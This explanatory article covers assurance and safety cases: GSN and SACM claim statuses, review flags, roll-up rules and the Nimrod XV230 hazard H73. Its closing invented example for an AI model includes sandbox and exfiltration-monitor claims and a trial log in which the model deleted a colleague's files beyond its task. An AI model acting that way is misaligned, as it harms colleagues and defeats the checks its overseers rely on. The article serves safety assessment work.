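# Assurance cases that mark individual safety claims for human review

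## What an assurance case is and why single claims are flagged

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Companies and regulators use these cases when deciding whether to build, buy, license or switch on something that could hurt people, such as a reactor, a railway, a military aircraft or, in proposals and company policies since about 2024, a large AI model. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment", so a case for a robot in a hospital corridor does not cover the same robot in the hospital car park.

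The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators stopped prescribing designs and instead set goals that operators had to show they had met. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing also adopted safety cases, each after its own disaster, which for housing was the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Despite this wide adoption, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) finds little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think well of them. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them on "face validity". Safety cases do shift the burden of proof, because a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

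### A small example and two notations

An invented assurance case for a robot that carries medicines around a hospital has the top claim "The robot is acceptably safe to use in the ground-floor corridors." Two sub-claims support it. The first is "The robot stops before it touches a person who steps into its path", backed by a report on 500 test runs in which engineers pushed a dummy in front of the robot and the robot stopped every time. The second is "Ward staff can halt the robot within five seconds", backed by a log of drills. The argument connecting these to the top claim is that collision is the only serious hazard, the robot's own brakes prevent nearly all collisions, and staff can deal with the rest.

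A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the author wants the reader to accept. Evidence is a test result, analysis, record or expert judgement that the author cites to support a claim. The argument is the reasoning by which lower claims or evidence justify a higher claim, and it is the part people most often leave out. Buhl and colleagues treat it as the defining feature of a safety case, since good test reports do not make a safety case until someone explains why they are enough.

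Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, draws the case as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, called "goals". Circles, called "solutions", refer to items of evidence, and parallelograms, called "strategies", describe the reasoning between a goal and the goals below it. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. For the robot, a GSN author would put the top claim above the two sub-claims, put the test report and the drill log beneath them, and attach "collision is the only serious hazard" as an assumption. Arrows from a parent goal to two sub-goals mean that if both sub-goals are true, the parent is established. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a claim could then support itself, but one goal may support several parents. SCSC says that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true, and that the reader has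 to decide how far to believe it.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the safety consultancy Adelard, uses fewer shapes. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists only the three elements in the name. A claim might be "Unit testing is complete", and an argument might be "argue by considering safety of subsystems". An evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. Context and definitions go in the text of the claim. Adelard allows an author to skip the argument node where the reasoning is straightforward or the audience knows it well.

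*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Neither notation forbids this, but the GSN standard warns against it. Its example is a claim that a plant has defence in depth, supported only by a reference to the plant design. A reader may well not see how the claim follows from the design. Whether a step is obvious enough to leave out depends on the reader, so the rules of a notation cannot settle it.

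### Why one approval for the whole case is too coarse

A real case has far more than three claims. Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases as documents that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. They note that these documents, which analyze both the whole system and its components, can be lengthy. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, listed "bureaucratic length", "a failure to see the wood for the trees" and "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of military safety cases. A single signature on the last page covers strong and weak claims alike, and doesn't show which ones the signatory looked at.

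The weak ones can be decisive. In the robot's case both sub-claims are necessary. If the drills turn out to show that staff need forty seconds to halt the robot, the top claim loses its support, and another thousand successful braking tests would not restore it. (The robot may still be safe. The case no longer shows it.) Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, put numbers on the same effect in a fragment of a case about AI-assisted hacking. The fragment had seven components, which they treated as independent and all necessary, and to reach 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion they needed 99.3 per cent in every component. Lower one of the seven to 60 per cent on the same assumptions, and confidence in the conclusion falls to about 58 per cent:

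0.993⁶ × 0.60 ≈ 0.58

Six of the seven components are still strong, and a reader who skims the document will probably be reassured. A single failure does less damage where several independent arguments support the same claim, because the remaining arguments can still support it.

A review flag is therefore a recorded mark on one claim, or on one link between claims, showing that a person must examine it before anyone relies on it. Flagging a lower-level claim is of little use if the top claim still appears acceptable, so a case with flags also needs a roll-up rule, which determines the status of a higher claim from the statuses of the claims below it. For the robot, a simple rule could be that the top claim stays open while either sub-claim has an open flag.

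### Four kinds of claim that need a person

SCSC's standard suggests that tools might automatically search for structural faults, such as circular reasoning or claims with no supporting argument or evidence. Four kinds of claim still need human judgement.

Claims without evidence are the easiest to find. If the hospital's drills are scheduled for next month, for example, the sub-claim about ward staff has nothing under it in the diagram, and a program can report the gap. Assumptions are harder because the gap is deliberate. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, describes them as claims "without further backing". The GSN standard gives the example of an argument that engineers have eliminated all hazards, on the assumption that they have identified all credible ones. That diagram is complete under the rules of the notation, but the whole argument depends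 on the assumption, so a person has to decide whether it can be left unsupported or needs an argument of its own.

Other claims are supported only by expert judgement. For example, three robotics engineers might conclude after an afternoon's workshop that "collision is the only serious hazard", whereas a pharmacist would have asked what happens when the robot delivers the wrong drug. Such judgement is unavoidable, especially about events that have not happened yet, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a subjective estimate or see how the expert reached it. Reviewers can still ask who the experts were, what they knew and how they were consulted, which is why Buhl and colleagues want developers to record the method, names and results of any expert consultation in the evidence.

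A third difficulty is that a well-run test may not measure the right thing. If the 500 braking runs used an adult-height dummy standing upright on a dry floor, they are weak evidence of how the robot would brake for a toddler or a patient bent over a walking frame. The GSN standard treats this as a problem of relevance, and gives the example of test results from an earlier version of the software. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for a stricter style of assurance case, requires more specifically that evidence discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, including its negation. Runs with that dummy don't meet this requirement, because a robot that cannot see anything below waist height would also have passed all 500.

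AI developers often face this problem because many of their safety claims are claims that a model cannot do something. A model that fails a hacking exercise may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly. In their sketch of an assurance case, Buhl and colleagues add a margin for the improvement they would expect from a year of better prompting and supporting software, but someone still has to judge whether that margin is wide enough.

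Claims about acceptable risk are different again, because they are value judgements. Even if the 500 runs were a fair sample of life in the corridors, 500 successes are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. At that upper limit, if people step in front of the robot fifty times a week, there would be a collision about every three weeks. More testing can narrow the estimate, but it cannot settle how many collisions the hospital should accept in return for faster deliveries, or whether frail patients should bear that risk at all. Habli and colleagues therefore want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to understand and accept the trade-offs.

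Buhl and colleagues give an example of an explicit limit, under which a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. Stating a number is useful because people can dispute it. Actual practice is vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and judged the wording "vague and discretionary". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers mostly let capability thresholds decide what is acceptable, and that methods for judging a system's total risk, all its separate risks together, remain underdeveloped. Even without a clear limit, an author can make the value judgement in "the robot is acceptably safe" explicit by splitting the claim into "the robot hits fewer than one person a year"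 and "one collision a year is acceptable". A test engineer can then review the number, and someone answerable to patients can review the limit.

### Author, reviewer and approver

Three acts determine what happens to a claim, and organisations often conflate them. First, the author declares the claim's status, for instance that it is finished or still lacks support, using the values that the notation provides. This status reflects only the author's view of their own work.

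The reviewer examines the claim and records a disposition: accepted, accepted with conditions, sent back or rejected, along with their name and reasons. Under the order SCSC sets out, the reviewer first confirms that they understand the argument, then checks its form, then checks that the author has spelled it out fully enough, and only then challenges it and audits the evidence. If the argument fails one step badly, there may be little point in going on to the next. Under the standard, criticism should also be specific. If the evidence deals with only some of the known hazards, the reviewer should write "lack of coverage" rather than "insufficient argument", so that the author knows what to repair.

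The approver uses the case to decide whether the system may go ahead, which is a separate question from whether each claim is sound. An approver may refuse even though the reviewers accepted every claim, perhaps because the small doubts add up. An approver may also let the system go ahead despite a residual doubt, meaning a known objection that nobody has fully answered and that the approver knowingly accepts. Buhl and colleagues describe the same sequence, in which a developer produces the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker acts on it, and they note that a regulator sometimes fills the last two roles. Their wording blurs the roles when they say that, in their internal version, a review team "evaluated and approved" the case before it went to the leadership, who made the decision. Under the definitions above, that team reviews and only the leadership approves. SCSC advises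 authors to show early versions to the people responsible for acceptance, but expects at most a "non-negative" response from them. This means that they have seen no serious flaw so far, so it would be wrong to record it as acceptance.

An approver also has to understand what the case argues. A well-made document used to be fair evidence that somebody understood it, but Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that this evidence is becoming less reliable because AI tools can now produce cases that look coherent without any person having grasped them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers write a short case about their own understanding, support it with demonstrations that they can explain, predict and challenge, and list what they have not grasped and whether it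 matters. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them.

A case is a draft until the approver accepts it, even if it is well presented and has evidence under every claim. People may read a draft, criticise it and plan tests from it, but nobody may rely on it yet, for example to put the robot in the corridor. Approval can also lapse. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer must prepare a new case once the AI system has improved beyond the margin allowed in the old one. The new case starts as a draft, no matter how much of its text the author has copied from the old one.

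## The Nimrod aircraft: open hazards that did not stop approval

An approver can accept a case while many of its items are still marked as unfinished. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) did so with the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, the crew of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 got a fire warning from the bomb bay just after refuelling in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. The pilots turned towards Kandahar. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died.

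Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the Defence Secretary and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he agrees with the RAF's Board of Inquiry that fuel had escaped into a compartment low in the fuselage and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Most probably a tank had overflowed during the refuelling. The danger had built up over twenty years, as the manufacturers fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, added another for an air-conditioning pack in about 1979, and made mid-air refuelling permanent in about 1989. The crew could not reach the compartment in flight, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

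### How the hazards were listed and marked

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, including types that had been in service for decades. The Nimrod's took from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, was the main author and carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD office that managed support for the fleet, took over the third phase, which made it an author as well as the approver. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and reviewer.

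A case of this kind is based on a list of hazards, which covers everything the engineers can think of that might cause an accident. For each hazard, the case needs evidence to support a claim that it is under control. The Nimrod list included the fire risk from the hot duct as Hazard H73.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified" when it handed over its work, according to the summary that Parallel Project Training reprints. An open hazard still needed work, and an unclassified one had no settled risk category. A hazard could carry both marks, as H73 did, so the proportion with at least one was between 40 and just under 70 per cent. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required.

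These marks served as review flags, though they were not called that. BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73, but its engineers had identified the hazard and recorded that they had not dealt with it. Anyone who looked up H73 in the reports could have seen this more than a year before the accident.

### What happened at the handover

The project team learned about the work mainly at a series of meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems used these meetings to give the team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. He also found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

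The deception worked only because the customer did not check. Its project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision and did not read the company's reports carefully. The team also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case, and it did not follow its own safety management plan. Anyone on the team who counted the open entries would have known within an afternoon that the job was unfinished.

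QinetiQ was supposed to catch problems like these. According to Parallel Project Training's reprint, the company never clarified its role, and it sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. Contrary to the relevant regulations and standards, it later signed off BAE Systems' work even though no one at QinetiQ had read any of the reports. For an approver who didn't ask what QinetiQ had examined, this was probably worse than having no adviser, since an independent signature is a reason to check less.

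### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

After the sign-off, the project team "sentenced" the open hazards, meaning it gave each outstanding risk a final category. Haddon-Cave called the basis for these decisions "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The team classed H73 as "Tolerable", although a fire there could destroy the aircraft.

According to Army Technology, Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, later told the inquest that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have called for further action. Engineers usually work out a risk category from an accident's severity and likelihood, so a low enough likelihood can make even the loss of an aircraft look tolerable. If the "improbable" grade was wrong, the "Tolerable" category was wrong too, and nobody reading only the category could tell.

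The dates do not quite match. According to a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber told the inquest that the categorising took place at a meeting in August 2004, but Haddon-Cave places the wrong categorisation of H73 after the sign-off. On either account, the hazard received a reassuring label without the analysis that should have come first.

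The rupture of a similar hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004 was one more chance to reopen H73. Haddon-Cave said the incident should have been a "wake up call". It was direct evidence about H73, because the assessment of that hazard depended on how likely such failures were. But he found that safety cases generally went unused once they were finished. If this one had been in daily use, the rupture would have sent H73 back for review, whatever category it then had.

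### Why the marks had no effect

The simplest explanation is that the marks were in the reports and the decision was made from slides. The approver saw neither H73's status nor the total number of open items. A summary that gave the total would have helped only somewhat. Two in five hazards were open, so the mark alone did little to separate a fire that could bring down the aircraft from a minor matter with paperwork outstanding. An approver who was going to read only a few entries would also have needed to know which ones to read. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave "minor irrelevant hazards" the same attention as catastrophic ones.

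The marks did not delay approval either. Under a roll-up rule like the one suggested for the hospital robot, the claim that the Nimrod was acceptably safe would have stayed open for as long as H73 did, and the handover meeting could not have ended in a sign-off. The missing rule was not the MOD's only problem, since QinetiQ's sign-off already breached regulations and the project team did not follow the plan it had. Such a rule works only if someone is able and willing to refuse to sign.

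A strictly enforced rule against approval with open hazards would have stopped approval in 2004, while H73 was open, but it would have let the aircraft through as soon as the team changed the entry to "Tolerable". Under pressure to finish, people may clear flags without resolving the underlying problems. After the project team classified the risks, the Nimrod log looked more complete but was more misleading than when it showed the hazards as open. The decision to clear a flag therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the original entry, including a record of who made it, on what evidence, and whether that person was competent to judge.

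Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had already described how a diagram can hide the same problem. One of the "traps" that Haddon-Cave takes from Kelly's work is a claim in Goal Structuring Notation that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", which simply directs the reader to the hazard log. The claim looks complete, but its truth depends on hundreds of log entries that the diagram doesn't show, and some of these may well be open.

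Warnings were neglected even before the safety case. In July 1998 an RAF team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness reported low manning and declining experience, and warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* quotes notes of a meeting two months later that dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". That warning was also in writing and reached people senior enough to act on it, but it failed because they did not believe the team that wrote it.

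### Safety cases as paperwork

Haddon-Cave saw the Nimrod case as part of a wider problem. He found a "general malaise" behind it, in which those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. If people think they already know the conclusion, supporting it becomes clerical work, and they treat an open hazard as an entry to tidy up before the deadline. He called the general result "paper safety".

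In other military safety cases, he found that consultants had padded reports to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor", and that some had secretaries prepare the documents. Safety cases for old aircraft described the original design and ignored thirty years of wear. Auditors checked that a team had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was any good. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had any part in its safety case, and very few knew that it existed. Crews and maintainers knew how the aircraft leaked and how its ducts behaved in service, and that knowledge was needed to judge whether the fire described in H73 was really improbable.

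The complaints predated the Nimrod case. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001, heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic and that operators relied too heavily on outside experts to write them. A former inspector of railways told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

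### A fault in the method or in its use

Haddon-Cave put most of the blame on how people had done the work. He criticised named individuals at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the MOD, and wrote that a case drawn up "with proper skill, care and attention" would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. In 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management". The history of H73 gives his view considerable support. The method identified the hazard, which was then overlooked because several people failed to read, ask about or pass on what they should have. His claim that the loss "would have been avoided" is too firm, because a careful team might also have judged the fire improbable. But that team would have had to give reasons, and a maintainer from Kinloss could have disputed them.

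Haddon-Cave himself made part of the case against the method. He warned that Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a diagram that begins with the goal "the system is safe" invites its author to collect reasons for believing it. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid argued that the top claim should be that "the risks are controlled", and that the case should indicate where further action is needed. They also thought it counter-productive to reconstruct, decades later, the safety case that the designers should have written at the time, which the Nimrod project came close to doing. If railway companies and aircraft manufacturers made the same mistakes with different staff and regulators, individual carelessness is not a sufficient explanation. The method needs some protection against careless users, since it works only when everyone is diligent.

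The two explanations are compatible. Starting from the claim "the aircraft is safe" made it easy to treat open hazards as minor unfinished work, but it did not oblige anyone to hide them or to sign without reading. Rewording the top claim would address that tendency but do little to stop people from hiding hazards or signing without reading.

How much blame individuals deserve is also disputed. Haddon-Cave accepted that cuts partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. The organisation above the team was trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and Baber told him that he felt "abandoned" when it removed a senior tier of airworthiness supervision. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, on a critic's website, traces the failures to an RAF supply policy of 1987, well before the 1998 defence review from which Haddon-Cave dated the decline. An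 earlier starting date would spread the blame more widely, but it would not change what happened to H73. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, objects that the people Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply, though Baber did give the inquiry an interview.

### The remedies

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because the old name implied that the aircraft was safe. He wanted each type of aircraft to have a single concise case, backed by a single risk register, and the people who fly and maintain it to have a major role in writing the case. He summarized the qualities he wanted as "SHAPED": succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. Short documents would have helped with H73, since an approver is more likely to read them. The facts give weaker support for bringing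 the work in-house, because although BAE Systems left the hazard open, the MOD's own team called it tolerable.

On the day the review was published, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the mistakes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009). The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, began work in April 2010. The authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for people who prepare safety cases, still calls them "Air System Safety Cases" instead of using the new name, though it includes a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

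For single hazards, the most relevant guidance is the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, which requires the log to show what decisions people took, when and why. For each hazard, the log must either recommend further action or formally record that someone has accepted the risk, with a justification that it is as low as reasonably practicable. That would expose a "Tolerable" rating given without reasons. But many of the Nimrod's open hazards fit the first option quite well, since they came with a recommendation for further work that did not stop the aircraft flying. If someone has instead accepted the risk, the check depends on somebody reading the justification and being willing to reject it.

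## Claim statuses set by the author in GSN and SACM

Two published standards, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), let an author mark the claim itself instead of leaving the mark in a separate hazard log. SCSC issued Version 3 of GSN in May 2021. SACM is a data format from the Object Management Group (OMG), a non-profit consortium that writes standards for the computer industry.

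### Unfinished claims in GSN

When a claim has no argument under it yet, a GSN author draws a hollow diamond at the bottom of its box. SCSC calls such a goal "undeveloped". The diamond can also go on a strategy, the shape that describes a step of reasoning. In the hospital robot's case, the goal "Ward staff can halt the robot within five seconds" would have a diamond until the drills had taken place. The diamond shows that the author knows the argument is missing, so a goal with nothing beneath it and no diamond is probably an oversight.

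A second mark, "uninstantiated", shows that a claim still contains a blank to fill in. Authors often reuse argument patterns with blanks in curly brackets, such as "{Hazard X} is sufficiently mitigated". This claim cannot be true or false until the author replaces the blank with a real hazard. A goal can carry both marks. When an author divides a large case into modules, another mark shows that a goal's support will come from a different module, such as one that a supplier is still writing.

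SCSC wants authors to clear the pattern marks before they deliver a case, unless they deliver a template with a table of values for its blanks. This rule doesn't cover the plain diamond, which is part of the core notation and marks a goal as undeveloped. SCSC defines an undeveloped goal as one that the author intentionally left undeveloped. A finished case can therefore contain diamonds, and the recipient has to decide whether to accept them.

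An oval with the letter A marks an assumption, which is a statement left "intentionally unsubstantiated". An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so the author need not repeat it lower down. This keeps diagrams tidy, but a specialist who reads only the page on brakes may miss an assumption on a page higher up in the argument.

Sometimes the author should change the claim instead of marking it. If a search for evidence fails, SCSC advises the author to work out what the existing evidence does support, reword the claim to match, and then recheck every claim higher in the diagram that relied on the old wording. If the drills show that staff need forty seconds, the author could claim "within forty-five seconds" and then check whether the top claim still follows, since it might follow only for a slower robot.

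### Challenges and defeat in GSN

Version 3 also added a "dialectic extension" for drawing objections in the same diagram as the argument. SCSC's slides *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connect the extension with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

To challenge something in the diagram, someone adds an ordinary goal or solution and draws a dashed arrow from it to the target. The target can be any element, including an assumption, or one of the arrows. An added goal, called a counter-goal, states an opposing claim and needs its own evidence before the challenge is complete. An added solution, called a counter-solution, points directly to evidence against the target. If the challenge succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target to mark it as "defeated". People can also challenge a challenge, and if they succeed, the original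 target is no longer defeated.

Some tools store the same information as text. One is gsn2x, which draws GSN diagrams from text files. Its page *Dialectic Extension* marks the counter-evidence with the line "challenges: G5" and the goal with a separate line, "defeated: true". The author types both, and so can record an objection but forget to mark the goal as defeated. The tool's field list, *Syntax in YAML*, also makes "undeveloped" and "supportedBy" mutually exclusive. A goal with some evidence, but not enough, therefore cannot be marked undeveloped, although such claims are very common in practice.

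A critic must challenge the part of the diagram where the fault lies. SCSC warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when the fault is in how the argument uses it. For example, the report on the robot's 500 braking runs may be accurate but reveal little about toddlers because the dummy was adult height. Crossing out the report may lead the engineers to repeat the same runs, whereas crossing out the arrow from the report to the claim shows them that they need a different test. Where several sub-goals jointly support a goal, SCSC treats their arrows as indivisible, so the critic must first add a strategy box describing the joint step and then challenge the box.

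SCSC leaves open what an unanswered challenge means. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target stays defeated unless someone defeats the challenge. SCSC also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt for people to resolve later. Two companies could draw the same dashed arrow and mean different things by it, so a case needs a note on which process its authors followed.

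According to SCSC, experts judge how far defeat spreads. In one of its examples, a goal rests on three sub-goals, which might cover the product, the development process and experience in the field. Counter-evidence defeats the third sub-goal, and the experts decide that the parent goal still holds, with weaker support. In another example, they reject the reasoning between a goal and its two sub-goals but still believe the goal, which has no support until the author repairs the diagram. GSN has a cross for "defeated" but no mark for "weakened", so a reader who looks only at the diagram sees an ordinary goal. SCSC therefore suggests explaining such decisions in the accompanying text.

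Defeaters may stay in a finished diagram. Some are answered objections, kept to show that the authors looked for problems, and others may be residual doubts that the responsible people have accepted. An unanswered objection that everyone forgot looks the same as an accepted one. SCSC also suggests tools that hide the objections, or graphical layers that switch them on and off. An approver who sees only the view without objections would be in much the same position as the Nimrod approvers with their slides.

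### How SACM stores claims and links

GSN is mainly for people reading diagrams, while OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)*, version 2.1 (2020), is mainly for programs exchanging files. A metamodel lists the kinds of record a file may contain, the fields each record may have and how records may connect. With a shared metamodel, a supplier can write a case in one program and a regulator can open it in another. SACM also has its own drawing symbols, but the underlying records are XML, a structured text format.

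In SACM, a Claim record holds a statement, and an Artifact record describes an item such as a test report, including its version and date. An ArtifactReference cites the artifact in the argument, where the same report can support several claims. Links are also records. An AssertedInference runs from one or more claims to a higher claim, an AssertedEvidence link runs from an artifact reference to a claim, and an AssertedContext link ties a claim to the conditions under which it holds. SACM links run from the support to the thing supported, whereas GSN arrows point from a goal down to its support, so a program that converts between the two has to reverse them.

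These names include the word "asserted" because, as OMG notes, declaring a link between evidence and claim "is itself an assertion on behalf of the user". The author asserts that the report helps to establish the claim, and can be wrong about that even if the report is accurate and the claim is true. SACM therefore treats both claims and links as types of Assertion and gives them the same status field. A person who doubts only the relevance of a report can mark the link without changing the report or the claim.

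GSN offers part of this, since an author can put a cross on an arrow but not a diamond. The author can also add a solid square to an arrow, a piece of evidence or a piece of context to show that a separate argument explains why people should trust it. SCSC illustrates this with an argument about an insulin pump, in which the authors list remaining doubts about the design document, including that the commercial word processor might have been faulty. They answer that nobody has reported such faults and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. SACM's counterpart is the "metaClaim", a claim about another claim or link, such as how much confidence it deserves.

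### The six declaration values

Every claim and link in SACM has exactly one of six values. The meanings below follow OMG; the examples are invented.

| Value | What the author declares | Example from the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The claim or link holds. This is the default. | "The robot stops before it touches a person", with the braking report attached |
| needsSupport | Further argument or evidence is still to come. | "Ward staff can halt the robot within five seconds", before the drills |
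| assumed | The author takes it as true without supporting it. | "Collision is the only serious hazard" |
| axiomatic | It is true in itself and needs no argument. | "A robot that is standing still is not driving into anyone" |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned it. | "Ward staff can halt the robot within five seconds", after drills that took forty |
| asCited | It takes its status from a claim elsewhere that it cites. | "The battery will not catch fire", cited from the battery maker's own case |

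The default status, "asserted", causes the most trouble because it applies equally to well-supported claims and to claims that the author typed in and never returned to. OMG expects support for an asserted claim to follow but allows it to be missing while the argument is incomplete. To separate supported claims from unsupported ones, software has to ignore the status field and look for links that end at the claim.

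An author doesn't have to support a claim marked "assumed" or "axiomatic". An assumed claim could turn out to be false, whereas an axiomatic claim should be true by definition or by logic. The format doesn't test whether the author chose the right label, so a file that marks "collision is the only serious hazard" as axiomatic would still be valid. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check carefully any axiom about a matter of fact.

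"asCited" is the only value that software derives from another claim. If the battery maker changes its claim to "defeated", the robot's claim becomes defeated too, without anyone at the hospital copying the change. An open claim can also no longer be open because of an edit in another company's file that nobody at the hospital has examined. The battery maker may also have had a different use in mind, such as a warehouse where nobody mops the floor.

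The list has been stable since. Version 2.3 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* has the same six values with the same meanings.

### A worked example with six sub-claims

In the following invented example, a company wants its staff to use an AI model, M, with tools that let it run commands, edit code and browse the web. Six sub-claims support the top claim. The records are shorter than those in a SACM file but use SACM's names for the values and links.

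```
TOP: Claim
  text: Staff may use model M internally with tools
  declaration: asserted

C1: Claim
  text: Commands from the model run only inside the sandbox
  declaration: asserted

C2: Claim
  text: The monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to copy out secrets
  declaration: asserted

C3: Claim
  text: Staff do not give the model their own passwords
  declaration: assumed

C4: Claim
  text: An account without write permission cannot change production code
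  declaration: axiomatic

C5: Claim
  text: The on-call engineer can stop every copy within ten minutes
  declaration: needsSupport

C6: Claim
  text: The model stays within the task that staff give it
  declaration: defeated

E1: ArtifactReference   Report on attempts to break out of the sandbox
E2: ArtifactReference   Results of 400 staged attempts, 388 caught
E3: ArtifactReference   Log of a trial in which M deleted a colleague's files

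L1: AssertedEvidence    E1 -> C1    declaration: asserted
L2: AssertedEvidence    E2 -> C2    declaration: asserted
L3: AssertedEvidence    E3 -> C6    declaration: asserted   isCounter: true
L4: AssertedInference   C1, C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 -> TOP   declaration: asserted
```

C1 and C2 have evidence. C3 is an assumption about how people behave, C4 is true by the meaning of "write permission", and C5 depends on a drill that has not been run yet. The trial log is evidence against C6, as the isCounter field on L3 shows. The top claim is still "asserted" because OMG gives no rule for deriving a claim's status from its sub-claims. GSN leaves this to experts. A company that wants the top claim's status to change with those of its sub-claims has to write its own rule.

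### Two roll-up rules

One possible rule is that any unresolved sub-claim blocks the top claim. A sub-claim is unresolved if its value is needsSupport or defeated, or if it is asserted with no supporting evidence or argument. Applying this rule shows that C5 and C6 block the top claim.

The other rule reports the share of claims closed. Four of the six sub-claims (C1 to C4) need no further work according to their author, which gives 4 of 6, or 67 per cent. The company would set a pass mark, say 80 per cent. Both rules read the same six values, but they respond very differently when the author edits the file:

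| What the author does | Any unresolved claim blocks | Share of claims closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blocked by C5 and C6 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Holds the drill, which succeeds, and adds the evidence to C5 | Blocked by C6 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Holds no drill and changes C5 to "assumed" | Blocked by C6 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Splits C1 into four smaller claims, all supported by E1 | Blocked by C5 and C6 | 7 of 9 (78%) |
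| Deletes C6 | Blocked by C5 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Changes C5 to "assumed" and deletes C6 | Not blocked | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The percentage is reasonable for planning work because it shows a manager roughly how much is left, but it is a poor basis for approval. It gives the claim about passwords the same weight as the claim that the model keeps to its task, and it rises when the author splits an easy claim into pieces. After a successful drill, the case would clear an 80 per cent pass mark even though its records contain evidence that the model deletes other people's files. Even the 67 per cent figure overstates the support for the case, because only two of the six sub-claims have evidence in their favour.

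Only the last of these edits gets past the blocking rule. It lets the author clear both flags without learning anything new about the model, much as the Nimrod team did when it called H73 "Tolerable". The stricter rule may even encourage this, since a busy author can change a word in a few seconds, while a drill takes an afternoon. A company could partly prevent this by also treating "assumed" as unresolved until somebody else has agreed to the assumption, in which case C3 would block as well.

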